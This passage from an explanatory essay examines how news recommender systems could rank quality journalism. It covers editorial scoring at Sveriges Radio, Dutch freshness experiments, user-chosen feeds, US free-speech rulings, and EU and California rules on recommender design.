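In 2020, editors were giving most items the "standard" rating. When nearly every story has the same rating, the order depends mainly on freshness, and the playlist becomes close to a chronological feed.

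The scores also changed the journalism. *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), based on fieldwork at the broadcaster between 2018 and 2023, found that reporters spent less time at their desks and worked harder to capture sounds that conveyed a place. Zachrison counts this as a success, and it may well have improved the radio. But the sound of a street is a surface feature too. A reporter can record traffic outside the council offices without learning anything about the council's contracts. Learning about those can take time at a desk, reading procurement records.

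Critics of editorial scoring also worry about who controls the ratings. Zachrison argues that letting local newsrooms rate their own stories reduces metropolitan bias, yet he told Hamburg Media School that the 26 local stations needed "a common model" of what matters. *Managing Public Service* (2022) found that managers came to value the ratings as data for auditing the organisation's work and standardising news judgement, although nobody had planned these uses at the start.

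The cost of rating is a bigger obstacle for X than for Sveriges Radio. Sveriges Radio rates hundreds of its own stories a day, while X has even more posts to rank each time one person opens the main feed. A language model could do some of the rating much more cheaply. YepNews describes one that scores articles from 0 to 5 on values such as in-depth analysis and lets editors check its reasons. However, the model could still give a high score to an invented investigation.

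### The Dutch experiments

Het Financieele Dagblad, a Dutch financial newspaper, tried to add an editorial value to its existing recommender, which was trained on clicks. *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (Lu, Dumitrache and Graus, 2020) reports two studies.

The first study compared the five stories that editors highlighted on the front page with personal top fives for 115 readers. The personal lists included stories from more sections of the newspaper but by fewer authors. Editors' highlights covered about 30% of the roughly 70 articles published each day. One reader's recommendations covered only 12%, but all the readers' lists together covered 77%, which gave many more articles a chance of reaching someone.

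Readers also clicked on a wider range of sections, topics and authors than they had the month before. But the study had no comparison group, and the news differed between July and August.

For the second study, the newspaper's journalists and developers had identified two values they could build in, freshness and surprise. They chose freshness because it was feasible and low-risk. For half of 1,108 volunteers, chosen at random, the ranking became:

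score = 0.5 × predicted interest + 0.5 × freshness

The recommendations became measurably fresher, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy in predicting clicks. Lu and colleagues conclude that a newsroom can add an editorial value without making the recommender perform worse.

The change only slightly favoured newer articles, though. The freshness formula uses the logarithm of the hours from the start of the test to an article's publication. By the ninth day, publishing a day later added less than 0.01 to an article's freshness, on a scale from 0 to 1. A stronger preference might have lost more clicks. Freshness is also a proxy, which a computer can read from a timestamp, and it would favour a rewritten press release over yesterday's investigation.

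Other newsrooms have had similar trouble. *Designing What's News* describes editors struggling to build timeliness and local relevance into a personalisation algorithm. In *Balancing Needs and Values*, van Es and Nguyen (2026) found that Dutch work on news recommenders tended to favour features that served immediate business goals, for practical reasons rather than from bad intentions.

### Users

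The best argument for letting users choose their own rankings is that nobody then has to settle on one definition of quality. One reader can ask for investigations and another for umbrella stories, without either having to persuade an editor.

Outsiders could specify what a ranking optimises through third-party ranking services, which advocates call "middleware". Bluesky comes closest to this, with tens of thousands of feeds built by outsiders that users can choose instead of the default. A journalists' union could run a feed that puts original local reporting first, and anyone who trusted the union could subscribe.

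Users can also describe what they want in plain language. In February 2026, Meta's Threads introduced "Dear Algo", which adjusts a user's feed for three days after they post a public request for more or less of a subject. A user can specify a target with a request such as "show me original reporting on how my town spends money", but a model still has to identify the posts that meet it.

Omar El Malki and colleagues tested a more elaborate version, called Bonsai, with 15 Bluesky users in 2025. Participants described a feed in their own words and could inspect how the system built it. They found new material and filtered out posts they didn't want, but using Bonsai took more effort than they were used to.

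The effort matters because many people don't use even simple controls. When Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick surveyed 300 American YouTube users in 2023, 44% did not know the "Not interested" button existed. Of those who did, 83% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations. Platforms rarely publish comparable figures for alternative feeds, and the number of feeds on Bluesky does not show how many people read them.

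Estimates of how well the controls work vary widely. Liu and colleagues had automated accounts watch many videos on one topic, then tried to clear that topic from the accounts' recommendations. Repeatedly clicking "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page. But in a 2022 study of 22,722 volunteers, the Mozilla Foundation found that the same button prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. Mozilla looked at videos similar to ones that real people had rejected, which is a harder test than clearing one topic from an artificial account's home page.

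Low use of feeds without profiling does not prove that people are content with the default. Facebook and Instagram used to return users to the profiled feed when they reopened the app. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make it easier for Dutch users to choose a feed without profiling, and to keep that choice when they reopened the app.

The strongest objection to letting readers choose is that their choices affect other people. Honest road contracts benefit the whole town, but each reader decides only whether a story about them is worth their own time. Someone who has never heard of the contracts may also not think to ask for news about them.

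The people affected by a ranking can decide together what it should optimise. *What are you optimizing for?*, by Stray and colleagues, describes a volunteer food-delivery service that let drivers, donors, recipients and staff help design its matching algorithm. The designers built a model of each participant's preferences. Each model ranked the options, and the algorithm counted these rankings as votes. The new algorithm distributed food more fairly, and people considered it fairer. But everyone involved wanted the food to reach people who needed it, whereas a town may be divided over whether a news investigation deserves any attention.

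### Platforms

A platform can act much faster than a group of users or a legislature. Facebook took only days to boost high-scoring publishers after the 2020 election. The main objection to letting a platform choose the target is that it can drop a good one as easily as it adopts it, as Facebook did when it ended the boost soon afterwards.

Stray and colleagues also argue that relying on designers to find problems favours the designers' own moral views and the problems that affect them and their social circles. A problem in a small town's news, for example, could go unnoticed for years.

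The legal case for private discretion rests on free expression. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. The court held that choosing what to print is part of an editor's freedom. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Texas and Florida that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts.

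The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts because they had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority wrote that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards, and that the government may not override those choices just to produce a mix of speech it prefers. By this reasoning, a state that required Facebook to rank good journalism first would face the same constitutional problem as one that required it to favour conservative posts.

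The protection may not extend to every feed. In a footnote, the court said it was not considering "feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online". A company that ranks news by its own standard of quality therefore has a stronger claim to protection than one that only predicts clicks. X would probably argue that its feed does not respond solely to users' behaviour, because it also filters posts and labels some as bait.

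Claiming a feed as speech can also expose a platform to lawsuits. In August 2024 a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression. Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for other people's posts, therefore did not block a lawsuit over the death of a ten-year-old girl who attempted a dangerous challenge TikTok had recommended to her.

### What European law requires

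The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates recommender systems without defining news quality. The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, adds some protection for publishers. The table includes a California law for comparison.

| Rule | Requirement | Effect on the objective |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 27 | Platforms must state the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance, and any options for changing them | Disclosure only |
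| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Very large platforms and search engines must assess systemic risks at least once a year and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them | May lead to restrictions on a proxy |
| DSA, Article 38 | The same companies must offer at least one option for each recommender system that is not based on profiling | Restricts a proxy for users who choose that option |
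| Media Freedom Act, Article 18 | Very large platforms must give recognised media services reasons and 24 hours to reply before restricting content for breaking the platform's terms | None; protects publishers' right to a hearing |
| California, SB 976 | Platforms may not give minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent | Restricts a proxy for minors |

Article 27 of the DSA applies to online platforms generally, except those run by small companies. If a platform offers several ranking options, it must let users switch between them easily in the part of the service where the ranking appears. X went further than the article requires by publishing its numerical weights. Bekavac and Mayer note that regulators can demand an explanation of a recommender's design and logic, and that approved researchers can request non-public data, though the DSA does not mention source code.

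The stricter rules cover services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their systemic risks fall into four groups:

- illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, which include media freedom and pluralism
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being

The DSA lists the design of recommender systems as a factor in these risks. A regulator could therefore ask whether a feed harms civic discourse by crowding out local reporting, but the law sets no minimum for such reporting and provides no way to identify it.

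Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their interests. A feed without profiling can still use engagement signals and need not be chronological. When users turn off personalisation on TikTok, it shows them videos that are popular in their area and around the world, so the umbrella story could still come first in a feed like this.

Article 18 of the Media Freedom Act covers publishers that declare, among other things, that they are editorially independent and do not publish AI-generated content without human review. It gives them a right to reply when a platform restricts a story for violating its terms. If a newspaper's council investigation ranks low only because the system predicts few replies, the newspaper gets no notice.

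### Enforcement in 2026

The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, its first fine under the DSA, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. That decision concerned matters such as the blue checkmark, not the ranking of posts. In January the Commission extended its investigation of X's recommender systems, as it announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). In May it fined the shopping site Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risks from illegal products.

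The European Commission has moved more slowly on engagement itself. In February it issued preliminary findings against TikTok over addictive design, including infinite scroll. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view on Facebook and Instagram, naming personalised recommendations among the addictive features (MediaPost, *EU Commission*, 2026).

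On 6 November the Commission went further and preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of "rabbit holes", in which watching one kind of video leads the feed to recommend more and more of it. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender, and that one described it as "addressing a business model". Isola (2026) argues in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the finding has implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds.

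The finding concerns videos about sadness, isolation and body image, not the quality of news. It is also provisional, and TikTok can contest it before the Commission decides whether to fine the company up to 6% of its global annual turnover. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) counts it as the fifth preliminary finding against TikTok and notes that the company had not yet faced far-reaching consequences.

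### California's restriction on feeds

California's SB 976, passed in 2024, defines an addictive feed mainly by its inputs. It covers feeds that select or rank users' posts using information about the viewer or the viewer's device, with exceptions such as search results and posts from accounts the viewer has chosen to follow. Until the end of 2026, the restriction on these feeds applies only when a company knows that a user is a minor. From January 2027, companies must take reasonable steps to find out.

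The law restricts personalisation rather than engagement. Its definition would not cover a list of the day's most-liked posts that was identical for everyone, even though likes would determine the whole order, but it could cover a personalised feed that showed only careful local reporting from unfamiliar newspapers.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, challenged the law. In September 2025, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit refused to block the feed restrictions. It reasoned that whether a feed is expressive depends on how it works, so one association could not settle the question for all its members. The court did block a separate rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default. Google, Meta and TikTok filed their own lawsuits that November, which allow judges to examine each company's feed.

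### Should the law define good news?

None of these laws requires a platform to rank good journalism first. Such a requirement would have to define good journalism, and the Florida law in the *Moody* case shows how badly a law can do that. It barred platforms from demoting a "journalistic enterprise" because of what it published. An outlet could qualify by putting more than 100,000 words online and having 50,000 paying subscribers or 100,000 monthly users. The newspaper that investigated the council might be too small to qualify, even though the umbrella website might pass easily. A federal judge blocked the law in 2021 before it took effect.

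A definition based on accuracy would be more relevant but more dangerous, because an official would have to decide which stories were accurate. A regulator controlled by the councillor's party could classify the investigation as unreliable while the newspaper was still trying to prove its case. A government can put pressure on private judgements of quality even without such a definition, as the American dispute over source ratings has shown. CNTI also questions whether anyone should make people see news they don't want because a government considers it good for them.

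Supporters of process rules answer that the law can regulate how platforms make decisions without judging any article. A regulator could require a platform to choose its own standard for news, publish it, test the ranking against it and let outsiders check the results. It might also require the platform to report each year how much original local reporting people saw, without setting a minimum. The platform would keep its editorial freedom, and the public could at least see which standard it had chosen.

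This works only if outsiders can see the documents. In May, the European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration after the Commission refused to release a large social media company's DSA risk assessment. Bekavac and Mayer also cite a warning that audits without concrete methods can become "audit-washing", which makes a company look accountable without testing much.

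Enforcement will be harder for news than for clearly illegal material. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks what regulators can achieve with more contested content if they cannot enforce the rules against the sexualised images of children that X users created with Grok. Everyone agrees that such images are harmful, but people disagree about which news is good. A regulator that orders a platform to reduce harm to civic discourse must eventually decide whether the platform's measures are "effective". For a news ranking, that decision requires some standard for which news people should have seen.
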